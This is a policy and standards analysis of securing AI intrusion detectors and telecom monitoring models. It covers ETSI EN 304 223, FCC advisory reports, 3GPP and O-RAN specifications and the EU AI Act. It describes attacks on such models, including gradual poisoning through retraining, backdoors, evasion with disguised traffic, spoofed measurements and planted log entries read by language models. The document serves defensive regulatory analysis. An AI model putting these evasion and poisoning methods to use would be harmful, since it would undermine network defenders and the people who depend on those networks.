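In November 2023 the NCSC published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, which cover AI systems from design through operation and maintenance.

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, together with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which expanded the parts on deployment and operation. The guidance is for organisations that run AI built by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It doesn't cover a company that only subscribes to a monitoring service run by its vendor.

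Much of this advice applies to a purchased intrusion detector. The agencies tell operators to ask the developer for a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. They also tell operators to keep a list of trusted data sources and to inspect a new model in an isolated environment before using it. Before installing each new version, operators should fully evaluate its accuracy, performance and security, and they should be able to return quickly to the last good version.

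Other parts of the guidance fit network-monitoring models less well, because NSA and its partners mostly treat the AI system as something that network monitoring should protect. They advise operators to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which can be signs of an automated attack on the model. A detector that reads ten million flows a day receives such inputs constantly, so they are weak evidence of an attack. The agencies only briefly mention AI as a security tool. They suggest that operators weigh the risks before using it to automate detection and response, and keep a person involved where needed.

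### The UK code of practice

The UK government wanted something firmer than advice, so between May and August 2024 it consulted on a plan to write a voluntary code of practice and then turn it into a global standard. It received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan. The 11% who opposed it often argued either that no new standard was needed or that the government should make the requirements compulsory immediately.

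Respondents were more divided over how detailed the code should be. 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it did not, and the rest did not know. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) wrongly describes the 45% as a majority. Officials decided against adding detail to the code because they did not want it to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide from the company Kainos.

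They also shortened the draft rules on testing. Some respondents had called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The final version requires operators to test a system before deploying it and recommends independent testers, but does not specify what the tests should include.

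The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its main innovation was to use the language of standards, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code was still voluntary, and the government planned binding rules only for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI.

### From code to European Standard

The UK government took the code to ETSI, an international standards body, because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) issued the text in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with few changes to its substance.

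ETSI listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying the specification, including a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and a software tool from Nvidia. The European Standard made all of them optional background reading. One is NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, which classifies attacks and defences but sets no requirements. The standard cites the 2023 edition, although NIST had already published the newer one by Vassilev and colleagues. Because the reference is optional, this does not change what an organisation has to do.

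National standards organisations reviewed the text between September and December 2025, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December. CADE, a civil-society project on internet governance, considers this national approval the main difference in status between the standard and the specification. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025.

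| Date | Document | Status | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines from the NCSC and CISA | Advice | Nineteen international partners endorsed a common approach |
| April 2024 | NSA and partners, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Advice from seven agencies in five countries | Operators of AI built by others got detailed practices |
| January 2025 | UK government code | Voluntary code | The text separated requirements from recommendations |
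| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary specification | An international body took over the text |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European Standard | National bodies approved the text and had to adopt it |

National standards bodies, not companies, are required to adopt the standard. The Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard. A buyer of intrusion detection systems could still make it binding on vendors by accepting bids only from those that conform.

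In January 2026 the British trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that it expected the UK government would soon update its own code to match.

### Requirements and recommendations

EN 304 223 divides an AI system's life into five phases and has 13 principles, which are broken down into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement, marked by the word "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

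| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
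| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |

A "shall" binds only organisations that want to claim conformity. A vendor that releases an untested detector does not break the law by ignoring the standard, but it cannot truthfully claim to meet it. A vendor that tests its detector without hiring independent testers can still claim conformity, because independent testing is a "should".

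The choice between "should" and "shall" can determine whether an organisation has to follow a provision. The UK government announced that, after feedback, it had changed "should" to "shall" in the provision on continuously monitoring a system's infrastructure, but the published code and both ETSI documents use "should".

Requirements are least common in the parts of the standard that matter most for a detector that keeps learning. Only 5 of the 14 provisions under the principles on testing, updates and monitoring contain a "shall", compared with 44 of 58 elsewhere. Some requirements also leave a lot to an organisation's judgement. For example, operators have to apply controls to the risks they identify, but ETSI lets them consider cost and how much risk they are willing to accept.

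### Who has to do what

The standard assigns most provisions to one or more of three roles. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control the data it uses. These three are supposed to inform and protect two further groups, end-users and affected entities.

Suppose a company buys an intrusion detector and runs it on its own network. The vendor is the developer, the company is the system operator, and the team in charge of its traffic records is a data custodian. The analysts who read the alerts are end-users. If the company retrains the detector every month on its own traffic, it also becomes a developer, because it is adapting a model. It then has to document the model, keep an audit trail for its datasets and meet the other requirements for developers. A buyer could easily miss this, because the vendor may present retraining as a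 routine setting.

ETSI's definition of affected entities seems to contain a mistake. It covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on their output. The accountant whose laptop the system disconnects is directly affected but does not use the detector, so read literally, the standard counts her as neither an end-user nor an affected entity. ETSI probably meant to include people like her, since the UK government added the group after complaints that "end-user" left out people affected by AI.

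### Applying the standard to an intrusion detector

No provision deals specifically with network monitoring, but these are the most relevant to the company in the example.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Record where public data came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2) | Record the sources of all training data (5.2.4-1.1), and the address and time of collection for public data (5.2.4-2.1) |
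| Input checks | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | |
| Permissions | Give the system only the access to other systems that it needs (5.1.2-6) | Make human oversight possible (5.1.4-1) |
| Testing before release | Developers test before release (5.2.5-1) and operators before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1) |
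| Retraining | Repeat the data checks when the model learns continuously (5.2.1-4.1); tell users before an update (5.2.3-4) | Test again after a major update (5.4.1-2); be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |
| Logging | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs for anomalies (5.4.2-2); track performance over time (5.4.2-4) |
| Retirement | Involve data custodians and securely delete data and configuration details (5.5.1-2) | |

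The strictest rule on the origin of training data covers only public data, such as the BoT-IoT collection. An intruder who gradually shifts a detector's baseline, however, uses the company's own traffic. For that traffic, the developer must keep an audit trail of its datasets, but a list of data sources is only recommended. ETSI acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so these records help mainly with the clean-up. For example, if investigators find that malware was active on a laptop from 3 to 20 March, dated records would show which versions of the detector were trained on the laptop's traffic from those days.

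The rule on input checks is hard to apply to a monitoring model. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning data to remove errors, inconsistencies and "malicious content", but a detector, unlike a chatbot, has to process malicious content. Cleaning the training data thoroughly would also leave a supervised classifier with no examples of attacks. A sensible operator would check that flow records have the right format and plausible values, without removing attack traffic. For language models that read logs, a filter such as AIOpsShield would arguably meet the requirement.

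Limiting use of the model's API would also do little here, because the attacker's packets reach the detector through the network, and the operator cannot slow them without slowing the network. The standard gives such limits as an example of how to stop attackers from probing or poisoning a model.

The rule on permissions matters most for assistants that can take action. If an analyst has to approve every disconnection, the assistant can propose one without having permission to carry it out. If a company relies on this approval to control a risk, the standard also requires technical measures to support it (5.1.4-3). One such measure would be to mark the parts of a log entry that an outsider could have written.

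### Retraining and logs

The standard is weakest on retraining for this kind of model. It recommends a new round of security tests after a "major" update but does not define "major". In the boiling frog attack, each retraining shifts the detector slightly, and no single update looks major. A company could follow the recommendation for a year and never run the tests that would reveal the attack. The advice from NSA and its partners is stricter. It recommends a full evaluation of each new version of the model and thorough testing after any modification.

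The provisions on data checks and performance help somewhat. If the model learns continuously, the company has to repeat its data checks, but poisoned traffic can pass them because each piece looks nearly normal. Tracking performance over time, which ETSI recommends, can reveal gradual changes if the company compares the detector with both last month's version and one from several months ago. Keeping an old version makes this comparison possible, but the company has to know that version was clean.

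The requirement to tell users before each update is also awkward for online detectors. A detector that retrains once a month can meet it easily, but an online detector such as the centroid model updates itself after every event it accepts, so a literal reading would require a notice before each of those updates. A single notice explaining that the model learns continuously would presumably be enough, but the standard does not settle this.

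Operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them, so a company can meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs. The required logs cover "system and user actions", but it is unclear whether these include everything the model read. Someone investigating a planted log entry would need the exact text the model received. The advice from the NSA and its partners is more specific and lists inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors.

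When a company retires a detector, it has to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Otherwise, traffic records and a learned baseline would show an intruder what normal activity looks like. But intrusions can stay hidden for months, and investigators may later want the old model to find out why it missed one. The standard sets no retention period, so the company needs to set its own.

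### Whether it covers random forests

Many of the detectors in the earlier experiments were random forests or other collections of decision trees, with no neural network. The standard's scope is open to interpretation, but ETSI (2026) announced that it covers "AI systems incorporating deep neural networks, including generative AI", which suggests that it excludes simpler models like these.

The standard itself has a broader scope. It sets requirements for "AI models and systems" and adds that these include systems with deep neural networks, which does not exclude other types. ETSI defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data, and a random forest fits this definition well. The definitions of developers and system operators also explicitly cover all AI technologies.

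ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how to apply the April 2025 specification in several situations. Most involve chatbots or other language models, but one concerns a company that retrains a classifier, of unspecified type, to detect fraudulent payments. This example is the closest to intrusion detection, because fraudsters also adapt their behaviour to get past the model, and the training the guide recommends covers poisoning and evasion.

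Random forests are therefore almost certainly within scope, and a press release cannot change that. The definition of an AI system covers any engineered system that generates decisions or recommendations for goals people set, so it might even include signature detection. The requirements on training data would then have little to apply to. Researchers who build detectors only to study them are exempt.

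### What it leaves open

EN 304 223 sets no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum false positive rate, a maximum miss rate, or the size of input change that a model should withstand. It also doesn't list attacks that every model must be tested against or give a timetable for retesting. The guide explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for high risks to once a year for low ones.

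The standard's provision on threat modelling lists data poisoning and two attacks on privacy as examples, but not evasion. The privacy attacks are model inversion, in which the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs, and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. The general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks covers evasion, but a company that copied only the listed examples into its threat model would leave out the most obvious way for an intruder to get past its detector.

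Two vendors could therefore meet the same testing requirement with very different tests. One might run FGSM on lists of features, allowing only tiny changes, and report that its detector was still 96% accurate. Another might send delayed and padded packets across a test network and find that its detector caught only 40% of the disguised attacks. The first vendor's product would look better, although its test is a poorer guide to performance against real intruders.

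A single limit on false positives would not suit every network. A rate of 0.1% would overwhelm the analysts in the earlier example, but it would produce only ten false alerts a day on a network with ten thousand daily flows. A fixed list of attacks would encourage vendors to train on exactly those attacks.

ETSI's standard only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators. It could have required vendors to disclose the rates they measured and the attacks they used, without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then have compared products and judged whether the tests were realistic.

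Until someone adds such details, each operator has to write its own rules. The company in the example could set numerical limits for the retraining check that Barreno and colleagues proposed. It might test each new version on 1,000 recorded attacks, some of them disguised by changing real packets, and reject any version that misses more of them than the version from six months earlier or flags more than one in 1,000 harmless flows. A rule like this would make several of the standard's vaguer provisions precise, and an auditor could check whether the company had followed it.

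ETSI is preparing a companion document with more prescriptive rules where necessary, but it covers generative AI and focuses on deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. Another document, TS 104 216, covers conformity checks, and techUK described it as still in development in January 2026. That month, ETSI (2026) announced a method for automated, continuous checks on systems that change through retraining.

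### A new standard or additions to existing rules

Companies that monitor their networks usually already have security rules. An overlay is an alternative to a separate AI standard. It selects the security controls that matter for a certain type of system from an existing list and adds what is missing. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve access to a model.

The 2024 advice works somewhat like an overlay, because NSA and its partners linked many of their recommendations to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to all organisations. For example, their advice on recording a model's inputs and outputs refers to the existing goal on collecting logs. A company that already meets that goal can see that it only needs to extend its logging to the model. The agencies also want the person responsible for an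 organisation's overall security to be responsible for the security of its AI.

The UK government argued that AI needs a separate code because it differs from other software, and gave data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. Intrusion detectors are good evidence of this difference. Ordinary change control checks who altered a program and whether they had permission. When an intruder poisons a detector through its monthly retraining, nobody alters the program and the retraining is authorised, so change control does not detect the attack.

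AI needs some additional security rules, but they do not have to be in a separate standard. Much of EN 304 223 applies ordinary security practice to AI, such as keeping an inventory, controlling access, planning for incidents and giving people a way to report vulnerabilities. A company that already does these things for its other systems may have to document them twice. Some respondents to the UK consultation were confused by the number of government codes on cyber security.

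The two approaches overlap in practice. The UK government describes its code as an addendum to a more general code for software, and ETSI tells organisations to assess outside AI components in line with their existing software processes. For a company with an established security team, adding to its current controls would probably be cheaper and easier to audit. A vendor that sells detectors in many countries has more to gain from a single free standard, because its customers may each use a different list of controls.

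## 2020–2026: work by telecom regulators and standards bodies

EN 304 223 sets the same general requirements for every industry. Telecom operators have particular reason to want more detailed ones, because their models often help control the network as well as monitor it. Since 2020, telecom regulators and standards bodies have examined how attackers could mislead such models, but they have produced more advice than requirements.

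Documents from telecom regulators and standards bodies differ in whether they set requirements and whether they define how to test for them. A study describes threats and may suggest remedies, but it sets no requirements. A specification states what equipment or software must do, and a contract or law can make it binding. A testable requirement also states how to check a product and what result counts as a pass.

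### What a telecom network adds

A detector on an ordinary company's network usually raises an alert and leaves the response to an analyst. In a mobile network, software constantly assigns phones to cells and divides up radio capacity. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks with equipment from several suppliers, has defined a "near-real-time" controller for these tasks. It works on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to one second, which is too fast for a person to approve each decision.

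One open-source app for this controller detects phones with abnormal radio measurements so that a second app can move them to a better cell. Many of these measurements come from the phones themselves, so an attacker with a few hundred modified phones might report false faults to push traffic into a neighbouring cell and overload it. This attacker would use the monitoring model to cause the disruption, whereas most of the attackers described so far wanted to avoid detection.

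It can also be hard to find out who is responsible for a mistake. One company may supply the antennas, a second the controller and a third the app, whose model may have learned from a fourth company's data. If the app starts moving phones to the wrong cells, the operator has to work out whether the cause is the model, its training data or measurements from another supplier's equipment.

Mistakes can also stop people from reaching the emergency services. About 80% of calls to 911, the US emergency number, come from wireless phones, according to Brandon Abley of the National Emergency Number Association, cited in Communications Daily's *Carr* (2025). If a detector disconnected phones that appeared to be infected, a false positive rate of 0.1% on a network of ten million phones would disconnect about 10,000 healthy ones. If their owners each called 911 once every two years on average, they would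 together try to call about 14 times a day. The operator could still let disconnected phones make emergency calls by using a fixed rule outside the model, which no misleading input could change.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecom networks and sets binding rules on 911 reliability. The rules that the FCC (2026) adopted in June are meant to ensure that companies essential to delivering calls in the newer, internet-based 911 system have enough reliability and redundancy. A provider would presumably have to meet them whether or not it used AI. On the security of AI itself, the FCC has relied on advisory groups, and their recommendations are binding only if the agency turns them into rules.

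### Keeping people in control

The FCC Technological Advisory Council was mainly interested in what AI could do for telecoms. Its AI working group met weekly and heard 26 presentations before it finished *The Importance of Artificial Intelligence and Data for the Telecommunications Industry* (2021). One of the working group's four objectives was to identify the risks of AI and ways to reduce them.

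The paper made five recommendations. Four were for the FCC to include AI in its strategic plan, set up a task force on data, plan a better map of broadband coverage, and run pilot projects, with proposals that included a testing lab and self-organising networks. Only the fifth, "Keep humans in control of the loop", dealt mainly with safety, calling for policies and approaches to ensure the safe use of AI in the country's networks. This was advice to a regulator, and an operator could not test a model against it.

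The council also wanted more automation because it thought networks were becoming too complex for established methods. It studied a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which radios chose their own frequencies, which an administrator such as the FCC normally assigns. If radios make these choices continuously, a person cannot check each one, but people can still keep control by setting limits in advance. For example, an operator could cap how many phones an app may move per minute and return to fixed settings when the app reaches the cap. The cap would limit the damage from the false radio measurements described above, though an attacker could deliberately trigger it to turn the app off.

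By December 2022, the council had found that operators were increasingly using AI to run and protect their services, and that 5G chips included AI to improve coverage.

### The security council's three AI reports

In 2024 the FCC asked another advisory group, the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), to study AI security. The ninth council, CSRIC IX, was the first to examine the subject. In *CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups* (2024), the FCC asked it to review existing standards work on hardening AI, consider how to protect training data, and identify gaps.

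The FCC named data poisoning as a threat but confused two kinds of backdoor when explaining it. It warned that poisoned data could let an attacker insert malicious code into software, as in the SolarWinds intrusion. The SolarWinds attackers tampered with a company's software updates, not with training data. Poisoned traffic can plant a hidden rule in a detector without adding any code, so a search for malicious code would not find the rule.

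The council's AI working group had to decide which threats to cover. FCC's *Working Group 1* (2024), a December presentation by the group's co-chairs, lists the difficulties, including network complexity, the many types of model in use and the speed of development. The co-chairs wanted to pick out the relevant threats "without boiling the ocean".

CSRIC IX approved the group's first report, on threats from AI, on 12 June 2025. Jason Hogg of Microsoft, a co-chair, told the council that the main recommendation was to "start with a secure foundation". Operators should ask whether they would have enough protection if an attacker were already on the network. They should also ask where a model's data comes from, who manages the model's creation and whether they trust that party. According to Hogg, the report also stressed testing and validating a model's output.

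*FCC security advisory group recommends best practices for integrating AI* (Friedman, 2025) quotes the advice in the group's report to secure training data, models and their parameters against unauthorised interference. This would help against an intruder who breaks into a training database or replaces a model file. It would do much less against gradual poisoning through the network's own traffic, because the attacker may be a customer who is authorised to send that traffic. Capping each customer's share of the training data would help more against gradual poisoning. Testing a model's outputs only on ordinary calls and connections would also miss a backdoor.

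Vijay Gurbani of the communications company Vail Systems, the other co-chair, pointed out that AI models are probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong. He advised operators to consider the cost of a false positive and of a false negative. This advice can be made precise. If a phone has probability p of being infected, an operator that wants to minimise its expected cost should disconnect it when

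p > C_F / (C_F + C_M),

where C_F is the cost of disconnecting a healthy phone and C_M the cost of leaving an infected one connected. If the first mistake costs nine times as much as the second, the operator should disconnect only phones that are more than 90% likely to be infected. The probability has to take account of how rare infections are. An attacker can also try to keep an infected phone just below the threshold, so the costs alone cannot settle how well a detector needs to resist evasion.

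The report combined two subjects, attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. FCC chairman Brendan Carr emphasised the first, describing how attackers could use AI to exploit weaknesses in networks. Hogg likewise warned that AI-based attacks could exploit small vulnerabilities that companies had overlooked. Companies might respond by installing patches they had put off, which is sensible but does not make a detector harder to mislead.

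The working group dropped a few subjects for lack of time or expertise. Gurbani asked future councils to study in depth the security of internet-connected devices, including those in industrial control systems. Such devices could be a source of poisoned data for monitoring models, as in the 2020 experiment with home gateways.

The second AI report, on best practices for the ethical and practical use of AI, was due in September 2025, and the FCC (2025) scheduled a council meeting for the 25th of that month. The third covered best practices for AI in public safety networks, and the FCC (2026) scheduled a vote on it for the council's final meeting, on 24 March. The best practices in both reports are advice to operators, who would be legally obliged to follow them only if the FCC adopted rules requiring it.

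### The 6G report and the next council

The agenda for the March 2026 meeting also included a report on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The FCC had estimated in 2024 that commercial 6G was at least seven years away, which left time to influence its design. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) describes the council's concern that greater reliance on AI, software and cloud systems would create new weaknesses.

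*The Architectural Imperative of 6G*, by the security company Palindrome Tech, reports that the council listed data poisoning, evasion and model inversion among the threats to 6G. In 5G, operators use AI mostly to manage the network, whereas designers expect 6G to rely on it for the radio link itself, for sharing frequencies and for dividing one physical network into several virtual ones. The council therefore recommended that engineers analyse threats, including those to the process that trains and validates models, while they are still writing the 6G standards.

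It also recommended "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user and component instead of trusting those already inside. This would make it harder for an outsider to impersonate a base station or replace a model. But a phone can prove its identity and still send false measurements, so operators would need separate checks on the data. The council had no power to require its measures, although Palindrome calls them a "mandatory" baseline.

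The FCC (2026) set up CSRIC X in March for a two-year term. Its six working groups cover unused fibre-optic cable, submarine cables, large collections of SIM cards used for malicious purposes, common causes of "sunny day" outages (those unrelated to storms or other disasters), access to 911, and network security. None is named for AI. The network security group focuses on ransomware and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. It could reasonably examine whether such attackers can poison or evade a detector, and the outages group could look at models that diagnose faults, but neither group's title requires this work.

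Gurbani and Hogg sit on the new council, so some of its members know the earlier work. But no group is responsible for turning the CSRIC IX advice into tests or filling the gap on internet-connected devices that Gurbani described.

### The monitoring model inside a 5G core

3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has defined a monitoring function for 5G called the network data analytics function (NWDAF). It collects data from the rest of the network and produces statistics and predictions. Its specification, TS 23.288, includes the detection of devices that behave abnormally, for example by appearing in an unexpected place, sending unusually large flows or apparently taking part in a denial-of-service attack. Other parts of the core network can request these findings and respond to them, for instance by ending the device's data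 session.

An attacker who could imitate or manipulate someone else's device might therefore get the network to disconnect it.

Later versions of the specification separate model training from model use and allow several analytics functions to train a model together through federated learning. 3GPP's main 5G security specification, TS 33.501, sets requirements for which functions may obtain data or models and which may join this training. These requirements should stop an impostor from submitting changes to the shared model, but they do not stop a genuine function from learning from poisoned traffic, as happened with the home gateways.

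3GPP also writes security tests for individual network products, and TS 33.521 covers the NWDAF. Each test gives a laboratory the setup, the steps and the expected result. Much of the testing covers software security, such as access controls, passwords and logs. A product could pass these tests and still contain a model that misses most disguised attacks. A test for this weakness would need a set of altered traffic, a limit on what the attacker can change and a maximum miss rate.

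3GPP's security group has also published several studies of AI, which describe problems and compare possible solutions. A solution becomes a requirement only if the group later writes it into a specification, so a vendor that claims to follow a study has not shown that it meets any 3GPP requirement.

### O-RAN, ITU and ETSI

Supplier security is a particular concern for the O-RAN Alliance because its design lets operators install other companies' apps on the radio controller. The alliance's security group lists training-data poisoning and model tampering among the threats to such networks, and has produced a separate study of AI security. The alliance also publishes security requirements and tests for its components. Checking an app's digital signature, for example, can show that nobody has altered the app since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier trained the model on clean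 data.

The 2019 recommendation Y.3172 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, describes an architecture for adding machine learning to a network. It includes a "sandbox", an isolated environment where operators can train and test a model before it affects live traffic. An operator could replay false radio measurements there and see how many phones the model moves, without cutting off real calls. But the recommendation does not set a minimum result for a model to pass such a test. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country makes them law.

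A sandbox is also a poor test of some feedback effects. When a model moves phones to another cell, it changes the traffic there, which changes the next measurements. Recorded data does not change with the model's decisions, so an operator would need a simulator or a small trial on the live network to find an attack that builds up over several decisions.

Canada's telecom ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), has drawn on this international work. ISED's *Principles on Artificial Intelligence adoption in the telecommunications industry* mentions guidelines for securing AI models and a technical report in progress on the security of AI in telecoms. ETSI's TR 104 051 covers the same subject. ETSI's technical reports (TRs) contain explanations but no requirements, so an operator could use TR 104 051 to help apply EN 304 223 to a radio controller but could not conform to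 the report itself.

ISED also points to guidance on autonomous networks from the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance and a "maturity roadmap" for responsible AI from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. ISED describes the roadmap as a governance framework. Such a framework can show whether someone in a company is responsible for a model's risks, but it does not measure how the model performs under attack.

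| Document | Type | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TR 104 051 | Study | An explanation of AI security in telecoms |
| O-RAN study of AI security | Study | Threats to models in the radio network |
| 3GPP TS 33.501 | Specification | Control over who can obtain data and models or join shared training |
| ITU-T Y.3172 | Voluntary recommendation | An architecture with an isolated place to test models |
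| 3GPP TS 33.521 | Testable requirements | Security tests for products that contain the analytics function |

### India's ratings and incident records

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has tried to define tests for models themselves, starting with fairness. Under its voluntary standard of July 2023, an assessor examines the risk of bias, chooses measures and thresholds, and then tests the system against them.

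Suppose a model that detects fraudulent calls wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate callers in cities and 1% in rural areas. A fairness test could show that legitimate rural callers are ten times as likely to be wrongly blocked, but not whether criminals can evade the model. If criminals found a way to disguise their calls that raised the share of fraudulent calls it misses from 5% to 60% in both areas, the model would treat the two areas equally in this respect while missing most of the disguised calls.

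TEC has also drafted a standard for rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks. Robustness is closer to security, but the word covers both accidental faults and deliberate attacks, and a model can withstand one much better than the other. In the earlier example of a detector with 40 features, an attacker who shifted every feature by 0.1 in the worst direction lowered the total by 2. If faulty equipment shifts each feature by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out. The typical change in the total is then

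0.05 × √40 ≈ 0.3,

which is less than a sixth of what the attacker achieved. A detector could therefore do very well in tests with random errors and still be easy to evade.

If a detector catches 95% of attacks when some measurements are missing but 40% when an attacker disguises the traffic, a single average rating of about 68% would hide the difference. An operator choosing a detector would need to know both figures and which changes the tester allowed the attacker to make.

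TEC's 2025 standard on AI incidents provides a common structure and set of categories for databases of AI failures in telecoms and other critical digital infrastructure, so that organisations can compare what went wrong. It is currently hard to tell whether attackers rarely mislead monitoring models or whether operators rarely notice and report it. Consistent records would help to answer this, especially if they included the model's version, the dates of its training data and whether an outsider could have influenced that data.

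A common format does not oblige anyone to file a report, however, and operators may not want to publicise their failures. The records would also be biased towards mistakes that people notice. If a model wrongly disconnects thousands of phones, customers will complain within minutes, but if it misses an intruder, the operator may not find out for months.

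## 2024–2026: legal duties on AI in networks and security products

Network operators can ignore advice about their monitoring models, but they must comply with laws and contract terms. Two European Union laws from 2024, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, could apply to an AI intrusion detector. In the United States, some of the firmest requirements are those the Department of Defense (DoD) sets as a buyer. In December 2025, Congress told DoD to write security rules for the AI it uses and buys.

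### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter how the systems perform. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

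Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Legislators were probably thinking of discrimination, but the rule also fits a detector that retrains on traffic it has accepted, a process the boiling frog attack exploits.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify which traffic providers must use to measure the accuracy they declare, so a provider could report 99% accuracy on ordinary traffic and omit how the detector performs on disguised attacks.

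*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an attacker from those with natural causes, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 of the Act roughly follows this division, with one paragraph on errors and faults and another on attackers. The first would cover a gradual rise in night-time backups, and the second would cover an intruder gradually poisoning the training data, although the data could look the same in both cases.

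### Why most intrusion detectors are exempt

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks and data centres, so a detector that guards a mobile network might seem to qualify.

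Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, suggests otherwise. Legislators wrote there that safety components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. They added that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. (The law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes the text.)

The European Commission has since applied this to a monitoring model in *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples. The model monitors traffic on an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts staff to possible intrusions. The Commission does not class it as high-risk, but does class AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. The Act's rule on poisoning and evasion therefore does not cover the intrusion detector, although it constantly processes hostile traffic. The rule does cover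 the fire alarm AI, which few intruders have a reason to poison.

The exemption is defensible because the high-risk rules are mainly about safety and fundamental rights, and the Cyber Resilience Act already covers security products. But the Act is less specific than the high-risk rules about attacks on models, as explained below.

The exemption also has limits. The detector in the Commission's example only raises alerts and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. If its vendor added a feature that automatically isolates any grid controller that appears infected, an attacker could imitate an infection to cut a healthy controller off from the control room.

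The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The second test applies whatever the vendor's purpose, and a recital cannot override a definition in the law itself, so the vendor of the automatic version could not safely rely on the exemption.

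The Commission's draft guidelines give this vendor another reason for caution. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists six kinds of safety function from the draft, including controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. A detector that can disconnect a plant's emergency shutdown system might fall into that category.

The legal status of models that diagnose faults is less clear. The Commission counts anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical grid functions, such as load distribution or shutdowns. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. Both descriptions could fit the same software if the operator checks each anomaly before deciding on a shutdown.

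A provider can exempt a system on the high-risk list if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), scoring or ranking inputs is not a narrow procedural task, and recommending a decision is not preparatory. An assistant that ranks alerts and proposes disconnections therefore could not use either exception if it were on the list. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark.

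### Detectors inside routers

AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already falls under EU safety laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. One of those laws covers radio equipment, including Wi-Fi routers. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that applied this rule to AI-based cybersecurity components in connected devices. On that reading, a router with a built-in AI intrusion detector could have been high-risk even though a separate detector was not.

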